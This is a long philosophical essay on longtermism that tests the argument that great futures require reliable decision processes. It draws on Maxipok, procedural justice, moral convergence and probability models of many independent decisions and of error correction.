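# Do good long-run outcomes require reliable decision-making, and do reliable processes converge?

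## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, defines the strong form as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. Much longtermist writing is about how to keep humanity from dying out or permanently ruining its prospects. But a civilisation that lasts could do very well with its opportunities or waste nearly all of them, and it would be useful to know what separates the two cases.

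In the early 2024 essay *Beyond Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes on long-term strategy, proposed that a great future, one that achieves a large share of the value within reach, requires a reliable decision process. Such a future depends on too many decisions to get right by luck, so people today can work towards a world that has a reliable process for making them. A decision process is whatever settles the large choices about the future, whether a person, an institution, the practices of a society or some mixture. It is reliable if it gets most important decisions right because of how it works. Cotton-Barratt also thought that reliable processes would probably end up agreeing about morality, or at least that nobody can now say which adequate process would be better.

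### Possible futures and what they are worth

Comparing futures requires an axiology, a theory of what makes one outcome better than another, and a way of handling uncertainty. The usual way is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a great future is worth 100 units, a decent one 1 unit and an empty one nothing. Moving two percentage points of probability from the empty future to the great one then adds 2 units of expected value, while turning a certainly empty future into a certainly decent one adds only 1. Cotton-Barratt cares so much about the odds of the very best outcomes because of calculations like this, though he said there are reasons not to rely on expected value alone.

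He illustrates the possibilities with a simplified diagram that stacks all possible worlds from best to worst. Vertical space represents probability, and horizontal distance represents goodness. Five kinds of future take up most of the diagram.

| Kind of future | Probability in the sketch | Value in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Reasonable | Far above almost everything else, and similar from one great future to the next |
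| Fine | Reasonable | Positive, but small beside a great future |
| Non-future | Reasonable | Close to zero; human extinction is the plainest case |
| Bad | Reasonable | Negative, but small beside a hellish future |
| Hellish | Small | Very bad |

A little probability falls on outcomes in between, mostly worlds where several groups divide the available resources and only some use their share well. Cotton-Barratt thought trade between the groups would make such mixed outcomes uncommon, and set them aside. He thought the great futures would be close in value because he expected value to scale roughly with the resources available to a good civilisation, which he did not expect to vary much. Delay would waste only a small fraction of them. He acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong.

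The cartoon has no numbers, and its author did not offer it as precise. It shows roughly what he would expect given some broadly consequentialist axiology (one that judges by outcomes) that he might come to endorse after reflection. Someone with a different axiology should draw a different cartoon. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one family of views on which value rises with total wellbeing but levels off towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, a very wide variety of surviving civilisations would be close to it, and reaching a great outcome would not take much steering. The cartoon therefore already contains a good part of what the argument needs, and a critic can reasonably start there.

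### Existential catastrophe and Maxipok

An existential catastrophe is an event that either wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or severely and permanently damages its chances of developing well. Extinction is one example, and a permanent global totalitarian regime would be another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

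*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple way to see what the rule leaves out. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if someone takes a certain action, and K the expected value of the future given that the world avoids catastrophe. Let P₀ and K₀ be the same quantities if the person wastes the time or money instead. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the action changes expected value by

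(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

The left-hand term is the action's existential impact, the part that comes from making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand term is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving future better or worse. Maxipok is based only on existential impact, and the essay gives an example where this leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation at every later time by 5%. If K₀ is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so following maxipok and choosing the world government makes things worse by 0.04.

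Trajectory impact would hardly matter if the value of possible futures fell into just two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and no action could lead to a future between them. The essay calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt objected that the essay was arguing against too strong a claim. He argued that Maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might adopt. He also found a weaker form of Dichotomy more believable: most things that could become permanent and push the world away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. On that view, they would themselves be existential catastrophes.

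This reply makes it harder to see how far Cotton-Barratt's own argument departs from Maxipok. In his sketch, a world permanently stuck with a fine rather than great future has lost almost everything, and Maxipok, read broadly, already advises against getting stuck there. The two differ because foresight is limited. At the furthest point anyone can foresee, a world may look OK, with nothing yet lost for good, but still have no process that could lead to a great future. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats avoiding catastrophe over the foreseeable future as necessary but insufficient, and adds a further target.

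### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A great future needs many correct decisions.
2. Chance will almost never get all of them, or nearly all of them, right.
3. So a process that decides systematically well steers nearly every great future.
4. Such processes reach much the same moral conclusions. A weaker premise, 4\*, can stand in for this one: people today should be roughly indifferent between the adequate processes, whether or not these agree.
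5. So bringing about such a process is a proper aim for action today.

An adequate process is one good enough, from a good enough starting point, to reach a great future eventually.

*Beyond Existential Risk* lists several choices that could become permanent, including the creation of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. These examples illustrate step 1, but the step also requires that mistakes in such choices lose much of the available value. If each mistake lost only a small fraction, a future could contain several and still be great. Step 2 is then a matter of probability, and depends on how many decisions there are, how likely each is to go right by luck, and whether they tend to go right or wrong together.

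Step 3 is inferred by starting from a great future and working out what must have produced it, so the inference doesn't show how often great futures happen. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to design them. An outcome that is very unlikely to arise by chance can be easy to reach for someone who aims at it. The essay adds that natural selection also produced flight. Nobody decided anything in that case, so "process" in step 3 should include mechanisms that work reliably without anyone in charge.

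Cotton-Barratt briefly states two more claims that he needs to make step 3 useful. The first is that establishing such a process is not vanishingly unlikely, and the second is that a process that decides systematically well will get pretty much all of the decisions right. The second claim is more demanding than it may seem, because if a great future requires nearly every decision to be correct, a process that gets a solid majority of them right will still fail. He presumably has in mind a process that can improve itself and correct its course. He uses the term "good reflective governance" for the condition in which an adequate process, or a good enough forerunner of one, is in charge of the future, and he expects such a process to take care that its successors are at least as well equipped to decide.

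Without step 4 or its substitute, premise 4\*, the conclusion would be hard to act on. If two careful processes ended up with incompatible ideas of what is good, anyone hoping for a great future would want to know which to support, and "bring about a good process" would not settle it. Step 4 removes this problem because it rules out careful processes ending up far apart. Premise 4\* leaves that possibility open and is only the claim that people today cannot tell which adequate process would do better. Since it is about present knowledge rather than where minds end up, it could stop being true as people learn more.

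Step 5 is a modest claim. Cotton-Barratt does not say that building such a process should displace work on survival, and he warns against committing to any particular design before anyone understands what it would need to contain. In a follow-up post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he summarizes the idea by saying that whether people can establish good reflective processes is a key determinant of how good the future will be.

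### A standard separate from the process

The argument has content only if a process can fail, which requires a standard of good outcomes that does not simply come from the process. Rawls (1999) makes this clear in *A Theory of Justice* by distinguishing kinds of procedural justice.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure sure to meet it. For example, if several people want to share a cake and the fair division is an equal one, they can have one person cut it and take the last piece. He will cut equally because he wants as large a piece as he can get. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

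A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence. That standard exists before the trial begins, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that a court will meet it. A court may convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the law carefully.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people voluntarily make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. But the bets must actually take place. A distribution isn't fair just because fair bets could have led to it, since they could have led to almost any distribution.

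If the betting table were the model for the whole future, whatever a fair and thoughtful process chose would be good because the process chose it. Step 3 would then be true by definition, and Steps 1 and 2 would be unnecessary, since there would be no correct decisions to miss. It also wouldn't matter whether different processes agreed, because each one's choice would be right for its own future. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore has to use the trial as its model, which his broadly consequentialist starting point allows. Rawls observed that a utilitarian has an independent standard for judging every distribution, and so regards institutions as more or less imperfect means of meeting it. Rawls applied the betting-table model to the distribution of economic shares, and only against a background of just institutions, so his use of it doesn't support extending it to everything.

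The argument may still be circular. The sketch relies on an axiology that Cotton-Barratt might come to endorse on reflection. If "good" means "what good reflection approves", and a reliable process is one that reflects well, the argument again looks close to trivial. It narrowly avoids this because a real parliament or culture can fall short of ideal reflection, just as a jury can reach the wrong verdict. The standard in the sketch also comes from one man's reflection, while other people or institutions will do the reflecting that steers the future. According to step 4, their reflection would end up where his would, but this is an open question.

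### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a mind would want after learning more, thinking longer and reflecting well by its own standards. An example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* shows how this can differ from what someone chooses. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition is box B, so a friend who knew where the diamond was would not help him by handing him box A.

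The idea goes back to Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what a very advanced AI should aim at. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things under those conditions. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to become raw material for paperclips, while disagreeing about much else. The proposal therefore does not assume that people would agree about most things, whereas Step 4 asserts agreement on a large scale, and not necessarily only among humans.

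Fred's case is easy because his goal stays fixed and learning one fact corrects his choice. Moral reflection often changes the goals themselves. A person may start out caring only about their own country and end up caring about strangers and animals. It is much less obvious in such a case that one particular end point was what they "really" wanted all along.

### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realism here means the view that there are moral truths which do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Anti-realism denies this. In an online exchange, one of Cotton-Barratt's correspondents contrasted the claim that an electron has a negative charge, which is true whatever anybody thinks, with the claim that vanilla is the best flavour of ice cream, which is a matter of taste. Cotton-Barratt placed morality between the two, fairly close to the electron claim. He compared its objectivity with that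 of the claim that blue is a more natural concept than "grue", a term philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. He also said that changing one's mind about morality after hearing an argument can feel more like finding a mistake in a calculation than like acquiring a taste for avocado. His correspondent thought that a morality based on what experts, or humans and some aliens, might agree on would still be anti-realist.

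Some writers use "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism" as labels for whether values converge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what would happen to moral values if people had to reformulate them in new terms. It describes a range of outcomes, and uses "moral realism" for the end where values that began far apart become very similar and "moral anti-realism" for cases where similar values scatter. This usage is convenient, but it conflates the claim that moral truths exist with the claim that minds converge, and either could be true without the other. There could be moral truths that many minds never discover, or discover and ignore. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an immortal dictator who learns what is valuable and does not care. Minds could also agree without any independent truth to guide them, because they share an evolutionary history or copy one another. *Moral Disagreement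 and Arational Convergence* concludes that a general historical tendency towards moral agreement is not enough by itself to defend realism against the challenge of disagreement.

So step 4 can be true on either view. Cotton-Barratt defends convergence in the companion post *moral realism*, where he writes that realism suggests convergence without strictly implying it, and that one can follow his reasoning without accepting realism. He also notes that someone who believes in both realism and convergence would presumably still need a causal mechanism to explain how minds with different starting points converge.

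## Why chance will not get many decisions right

Cotton-Barratt starts from the claim that a great future needs many correct decisions, but he does not list them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) do so in *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask the reader to imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, all of them wonderfully happy. These people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for mistakes that could make such a society lose much or most of the value it could have achieved, while everyone living in it stayed content.

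### Thirteen issues

The most obvious mistake a civilisation could make is to stay small. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilisation that fills a galaxy could be worth billions of times more than one confined to a single solar system. Nobody in the smaller civilisation would feel the loss, because extra people elsewhere would not benefit them. A large civilisation can still choose the wrong population. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources might be an enormous number of modestly happy lives. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold and subtracts value if it is below, so the same population could have negative value.

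Several of the issues are like this, with a possible mistake in either direction.

| Issue | A mistake on some moral views | A mistake on others |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A small number of very good lives | A vast number of lives that are only slightly good |
| Digital beings | Humans own them and treat them as they like | They get full voting rights, multiply quickly and soon outvote humans |
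| Wellbeing | Blissful beings without autonomy or growth | Rich, striving lives that use resources which could have produced more happiness |
| Space | People leave most of it as a nature preserve | People settle most of it |

Moorhouse and MacAskill add nine more issues. A society could accept too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, fill space with near-copies of one optimised life, or let some people live far longer and better than others. It could also discount the future too heavily. At a rate of 2% a year, a benefit two centuries away counts for less than a fiftieth of the same benefit today, so the society might use up resources that would have done far more good later. Other issues include how to weigh infinite amounts of value, what to do if the world is a simulation, and whether to cooperate with distant civilisations that nobody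 can contact. The last issue is the choice of a reflective process. The first generation with the power to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking hard about them.

The two authors don't claim to know the right answers. They argue that caution won't help much, because for most of these issues, no option guarantees a great outcome under most reasonable moral views. They also expect the list is far from complete.

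"Decision" here includes matters that are settled by default. If people don't agree on how to divide up other star systems, whoever arrives first will determine the division, perhaps permanently, because early settlers may capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever be able to use.

### Would people notice?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argued that societies usually don't notice their large moral mistakes, and that his own is probably making one now. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them, that happens on a large scale and for which much of society shares responsibility. His examples involve about a million victims a year, or a comparably serious wrong.

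Williams gives two arguments. The inductive one is that almost every other society has had terrible moral blind spots. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they couldn't see how much more was needed, and Williams thinks people today are in the same position. He adds that a generation free of moral error would probably follow one that was nearly free of it, but his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

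Williams admits that he isn't a historian and that some of this is his impression. Also, because he judges past societies by present values, any society whose values later changed will fail his test, whether the change was an improvement or drift. He can call the change progress because he openly assumes moral realism. Someone who doesn't share that assumption can still conclude that later generations will probably condemn some present practices, but not that they will be right to condemn them.

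Williams's disjunctive argument relies less on history. A society can be wrong in many ways, including about who has moral standing, what harms people, how to punish, and what it owes the poor or its descendants. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of fifteen independent judgements, such as that legal abortion is not a catastrophe and that high rates of imprisonment are not. The probability that all fifteen are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46%. So a person can be confident in each policy and still think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. Williams thinks this calculation understates the risk, because a full list would have far more than fifteen items and some would deserve much less than 95% confidence.

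He also says that many of the possible errors exclude each other, and that this makes things worse. For example, a society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. This does make things worse, but only slightly. If the fifteen errors formed seven such pairs with one left over, the chance of avoiding all of them would fall from 46% to 45%.

A tendency for errors on different issues to occur together would matter much more. In the extreme case, where a society makes all fifteen errors or none, each error still has a probability of 5%, but the chance of making none is 95%. Such a tendency would weaken Williams's argument, so he goes too far when he writes that the only escape from it is some systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible, such as the absence of any moral truth. But the errors would have to be closely connected to weaken the argument much, and imprisonment,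 abortion and world poverty seem to raise rather different questions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow Williams's term but use it to mean a large loss of value, whether or not anyone has acted wrongly, according to a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, which includes their essay. Serious wrongdoing doesn't always cause such a loss. A civilisation of trillions could wrong a million people every year and still achieve most of the value open to it. Williams gives good reason to expect that even a well-meaning society will get some important moral question wrong, but whether one wrong answer is enough to cause a large loss of value depends on how a future's good and bad features combine.

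### Multiplying and adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value is the product of its scores, each between 0 and 1, on several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones then does badly because its score for diversity is close to zero. In an example from Forethought's notes, six factors have scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Raising the lowest score to 0.94 would raise the product to 0.66 and the average to only about 0.94.

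They also calculate what happens if each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected value of the product halves with every factor added, so it is 2^−N for N factors and about 0.03 for five. With five factors, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one in the top thousandth is worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that 0.48 benchmark. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, about 69% of futures would reach half of the corresponding benchmark.

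A lot therefore depends on whether multiplying is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person with money, good relationships and good physical health may still have severe depression, and that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the level of people who do well on everything. They add that individual wealth has roughly the distribution one would expect if many causes multiplied together. These are only analogies. The case is more direct for total utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing. On that view, a civilisation that fills the universe with beings that feel nothing has no value, whatever its size. But not every good works like that, and a civilisation without great music might lose only the music. And if different regions of space make different choices, their values add, so a mistake in one region doesn't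 reduce the value of the others.

The size of each loss matters too. If every wrong decision removes just 5% of the remaining value, a society that gets ten out of twenty decisions wrong keeps about 60% of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, so this society would reach one without anyone deliberately guiding it there. If each mistake removes 30%, two mistakes are enough to drop below half. Moral views differ on how many decisions would cause losses that large if made wrongly. On some views, a wide range of futures would be great, though Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views less plausible than the rest.

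In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary MacAskill and Moorhouse posted online, Carl Shulman raised a problem with acting on the product model. If value is the product of a great many factors, then after any one improvement most of the other factors will still be wrong, and the future will still be an extreme failure. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth gains almost nothing compared with protecting a world that was otherwise on course to get everything right.

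MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and the random model supports him. Fixing one factor out of five doubles the expected value from 3% to 6% of the maximum, whereas with a hundred factors the expected value stays negligible. He also suggested improving all the factors together. If the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value of a five-factor future goes from 3% to 59%. With a hundred factors, an average of 0.9 still gives less than 0.003%, and it takes an average of 0.99 to reach 37%. Shulman's objection therefore helps Cotton-Barratt's case, because the more things have to go right, the more of the expected value lies in worlds where something handles all of them well.

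### Twenty decisions

The same point is easier to see with decisions that are simply right or wrong, not ones that careful thinkers may settle differently. Suppose that a future depends on twenty such decisions, and that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. If each decision goes right with probability p, all twenty go right with probability p²⁰. The numbers here and below are illustrations, because nobody knows how many such decisions there are or how often people would get them right.

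| Chance of getting each decision right | All 20 right | At least 18 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.9% |

Allowing two mistakes greatly helps a fairly good process but hardly helps the coin-tosser, who still fails 4,999 times out of 5,000. This matches Cotton-Barratt's claim that chance will almost never get all the decisions right, "or even close to all".

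People will settle questions such as population ethics for reasons like profit, habit or the need to win votes, so "by chance" in step 2 has to mean that those reasons have nothing to do with which answer is right. The 50% figure is only a placeholder. It is too high for a question with dozens of possible answers of which one is good, and too low for a question where most answers would do. For all twenty decisions to go right by chance in even 1% of futures, each would need about a 79% chance of going right. With only five decisions at 50% each, all would go right about 3% of the time, far more often than one time in a million. So step 2 looks safe provided that the decisions are numerous, separate and not easy to get right by default.

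### Working back from a great future

In Step 3, we infer what steered the world to a great future. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the share of worlds that have each kind of steering by the rate at which that kind produces great futures, then compare the results.

Suppose that a future is great only if all twenty decisions go right, and that 10,000 of a million possible worlds (1%) have a process that gets each decision right 99% of the time. The other 990,000 rely on chance, which gets each decision right 50% of the time. About 8,180 of the worlds with the process reach a great future, compared with about one of the worlds that rely on chance. Someone who learns only that a world reached a great future can be 99.99% sure that it had the process.

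This argument would fail if fewer than about one world in 860,000 had a good process, because most great futures would then come about by chance. So step 3 depends on Cotton-Barratt's claim that establishing such a process is not vanishingly unlikely.

The near-certainty also comes from comparing an excellent process only with coin-tossing. Suppose instead that half of all worlds have a process that gets each decision right 80% of the time, 1% have the 99% process, and 49% rely on chance. The 80% process gets all twenty decisions right in only 1.2% of cases, but half a million worlds use it, so it produces about 5,760 great futures, compared with 8,180 from the 99% process. The 99% process now accounts for only about 59% of great futures. If 18 right decisions out of 20 are enough, its share falls to 9%, and the 80% process accounts for nearly all the rest.

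The argument should therefore consider alternatives other than chance. Ruling out chance shows only that great futures almost always came from civilisations that decided better than a coin flip, and these could include a mediocre civilisation that got lucky. Step 3 of Cotton-Barratt's argument still holds if "reliable" only means getting most decisions right because of how the process works, since a process that is right four times out of five does that. But it doesn't follow that the process behind a great future will get pretty much everything right, as he also expects.

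For someone deciding what to work towards, though, the shares matter less than the success rates. A world with the 80% process has a 1.2% chance of getting all twenty decisions right, compared with 82% for a world with the 99% process. The 80% process produces many of the great futures in this example only because so many worlds have it.

### When one cause settles many decisions

All these figures assume that the decisions are independent, but the thirteen issues clearly are not. The right population size, the nature of wellbeing and the weight of suffering are all parts of a single moral theory, so a society with the right theory will tend to get all three right. The choice of a reflective process could settle most of the thirteen issues.

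Suppose one group writes its values into every later institution, and there is a 50% chance that those values are correct. Each of the twenty decisions still has a 50% chance of going right, but they all go right or wrong together, so the chance that all twenty go right is also 50%. If the decisions instead come in four sets of five, with a separate cause behind each set, that chance is one in sixteen. Success by luck becomes less likely as the number of separate causes grows, and a long list of issues may have rather few causes.

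A small chance that the decisions share a cause is enough to seriously weaken the inference. In the earlier example, 1% of worlds have the 99% process and the rest toss coins. If a single toss settles all twenty decisions in one in a hundred of the coin-tossing worlds, then coin-tossing worlds as a whole get all twenty right about once in 200 times, over 5,000 times as often as before. The share of great futures that come from the 99% process then falls from 99.99% to 62%.

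Cotton-Barratt could answer that a group whose good values shape every later choice is a reliable decision process, and that luck determined only who came to power. I think this is right in many cases, or at least fits his loose use of "process".

The answer works less well if the founders were right about twenty known questions through a single, very large piece of luck and left no way to deal with a twenty-first.

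If a single coin toss settles all twenty decisions, they all go wrong together in half of the worlds, which almost never happens with separate tosses. On the product model, the single toss is still better, because a future with ten serious mistakes has already lost nearly all its value and ten more make little difference. Someone worried about hellish futures, whose value is far below zero, should be more reluctant to let everything depend on one cause.

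### Catching mistakes

A process needn't choose well the first time. Consider one that is right only half the time but reviews each decision, catches 90% of its errors, and decides those cases again, reviewing each new choice in the same way. Let r be the probability that it ends up with the right answer. It is right straight away with probability 0.5. With probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 it makes a mistake, notices, and is back where it started. So

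r = 0.5 + 0.45r,

which gives r = 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. The chance of getting all twenty decisions right rises from one in a million to about 15%. If the process catches 99% of its errors, it ends up right 99% of the time on each decision and gets all twenty right 82% of the time, just like a process that chose well from the start.

Throwing twenty coins until all of them land heads at once takes about a million throws on average, but setting the heads aside each time and rethrowing only the tails takes five or six rounds. Natural selection, which Forethought uses as an example of how flight can arise without a designer, works in a similar way to the second method because it keeps partial successes and builds on them.

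But this person has to be able to recognise a head. The calculation above assumed that the process never rejects a right answer. If it also rejects half of its right answers, it ends up right 83% of the time instead of 91%. If it rejects right answers as often as wrong ones, it is back at 50%, because all of the benefit comes from telling the two apart. And if a coin-tossing process can't detect its errors on two questions out of twenty, its chance of getting all twenty right is at most 25%, however well it reviews the rest.

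Williams raises a possibility that most people have never considered, that the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain lets a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other. In the worst case, he writes, there would be 300 million unnoticed slaves in America. He uses this example, which he doesn't present as likely, to illustrate how a society could miss a mistake because nobody had raised the issue.

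Recognising a mistake also takes more than one person. In another of Williams's examples, a philosopher knows that people should protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that don't harm them. The dolphins benefit only once the three combine their knowledge and persuade the fishermen or a legislature.

After that, the society must be able to change. Williams mentions American towns where people can get around only by car. If they discovered a strong reason to give up cars, they would have to rebuild the towns almost completely. His more serious example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the matter. Williams thinks even supporters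 of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

There is some evidence that societies correct themselves. The blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out that slavery, genocidal war and torture as punishment are far less common than they once were, and cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes this as a sign of progress towards objectively correct values. However, these corrections have been slow, and ending slavery did not undo the harm to its victims.

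Some decisions on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list may allow no second attempt, such as those made in the first wave of space settlement or by a generation that locks in its values. Suppose that a process ends up right 99% of the time on seventeen decisions it can revisit, but has to toss a coin on three that it can't. Its chance of getting all twenty right is about 11%, against 82% if it could revisit them all. It is therefore very important for a process that relies on correction to keep decisions open until it has had time to find its mistakes.

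### What makes a process reliable

These examples rely on the assumption that a process has a success rate that someone could in principle know before seeing how the future turns out. Cotton-Barratt's definition in *Beyond Maxipok* is less clear on this. If an adequate process is just one that will eventually reach a great future, nobody could use the definition to identify one in advance.

*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes good reflective governance by its procedures instead: examining past decisions, anticipating future challenges and building institutions that can learn and adapt. One could check whether a government does these things, but it is then an open question whether that government will get the important decisions right. Cotton-Barratt himself mentions a thoughtful "paperclipper", an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, and a reflective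 dictatorship that ultimately misses what is valuable. Either could learn from its mistakes and plan ahead carefully. He therefore thinks a good process also needs some foundational moral values, though he says he doesn't know everything it needs.

It is better to treat reliability as a tendency to get most decisions right across the situations a process might face, whether or not the process succeeds in the one that occurs. The 99% process gets at least one of the twenty decisions wrong 18% of the time, and flipping a coin occasionally gets all twenty right. So step 3 is a substantive claim under this definition, and the calculations above are a fair test of it.

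It is hard to find out which processes tend to get decisions right. A weather forecaster can earn a reputation for reliability because the next day's weather shows whether she was right. There is no comparable check on decisions about population ethics or the rights of digital beings. It is reasonable to look at how well a process answers factual questions, whether it has found its own mistakes before, and how it responds to criticism. But a process could do well on all of these and still apply the same mistaken value in every decision it makes.

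## Routes to a good future without a reliable process

Cotton-Barratt's step 3, the inference from a great future to a reliable process, would fail if civilisations could reach great futures for reasons that have little to do with deciding well. Great outcomes might be so common that almost any free and prosperous society would reach one. Competition might favour people with good values, or people pursuing their own interests might produce what is best overall. People who disagree about what is good might strike bargains that give each nearly everything they hoped for.

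### Easygoing and fussy views

Many people would say that if everyone is rich and free to live as they choose, the other details of the future don't matter much. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view easygoing liberalism. By its standard, their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people is a great future, whatever those people decide about population ethics or distant galaxies.

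In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is one as good as the top one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. So anyone who calls common-sense utopia mostly great should prefer it to that gamble, and most people surely would. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their own intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, though that only puts it above 0.1. They suspect that such intuitions mislead, because people tend to think that life would be nearly perfect with one more thing and then want something else once they have it.

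They call a moral view easygoing if a surviving civilisation would often reach a future the view counts as mostly great, with people trying no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call it fussy if this would happen very rarely, say less than 1% of the time.

Much depends on whether value has an upper limit. On an unbounded view, it has none. The most plausible unbounded view is linear, meaning that the best achievable value rises in proportion to the available resources. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

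Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than others. The direct evidence for this is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they doubt he would have done it. They also mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A better reason is that nobody knows what kinds of minds and experiences are possible. Even someone who is unsure whether a few uses are vastly better than the rest should expect most of the value to come from those few. So on a linear view, a civilisation has to put most of the reachable universe to nearly the best use, and it is unlikely to do that by accident.

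An easygoing view needs a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and the ceiling must be low enough for humanity to get near it. A civilisation close to such a ceiling can make some mistakes and still lose little value. If the ceiling applies instead to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny fraction of the total. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so the view works like a linear one.

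Even then, the view may be fussy, depending on how it combines good things with bad things. Suppose that x units of good are worth f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), so that each extra unit covers half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1. If one unit is a common-sense utopia around a single star, that utopia is worth 0.5. For g units of good and b units of bad, separate counting applies the curve to each and then subtracts, which gives f(g) − f(b). Joint counting subtracts first and then applies the curve, which gives f(g − b).

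| Future | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good and no bad | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 units of good and 1 of bad | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Every reachable star good, except for one star's worth of bad | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, bad things use about one part in 10²² of the resources but still reduce the value by half under separate counting. On a view that counts separately, a good future therefore requires a civilisation with almost nothing bad in it, which is also a very narrow target. If terrible things can be much worse than the best things are good, as many people think, the target is narrower still.

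Joint counting produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. If a million galaxies were full of bad things and a million more were full of good things that exactly balanced them, adding one star with a common-sense utopia would, under joint counting, turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Caring only about the difference humanity makes can also, strangely, lead someone to prefer one option even though another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. And if value has a ceiling but no floor, a small risk of a terrible future can make extinction look attractive. In one of their examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A chance of the worst just above one in 10,000 would then make extinction preferable, even if the best future were otherwise certain.

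They conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. This is reasonable, but it depends on which strange implication a person finds hardest to accept. Linear views also have a strange implication, that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the case of the single star has a fair reason to keep an easygoing view.

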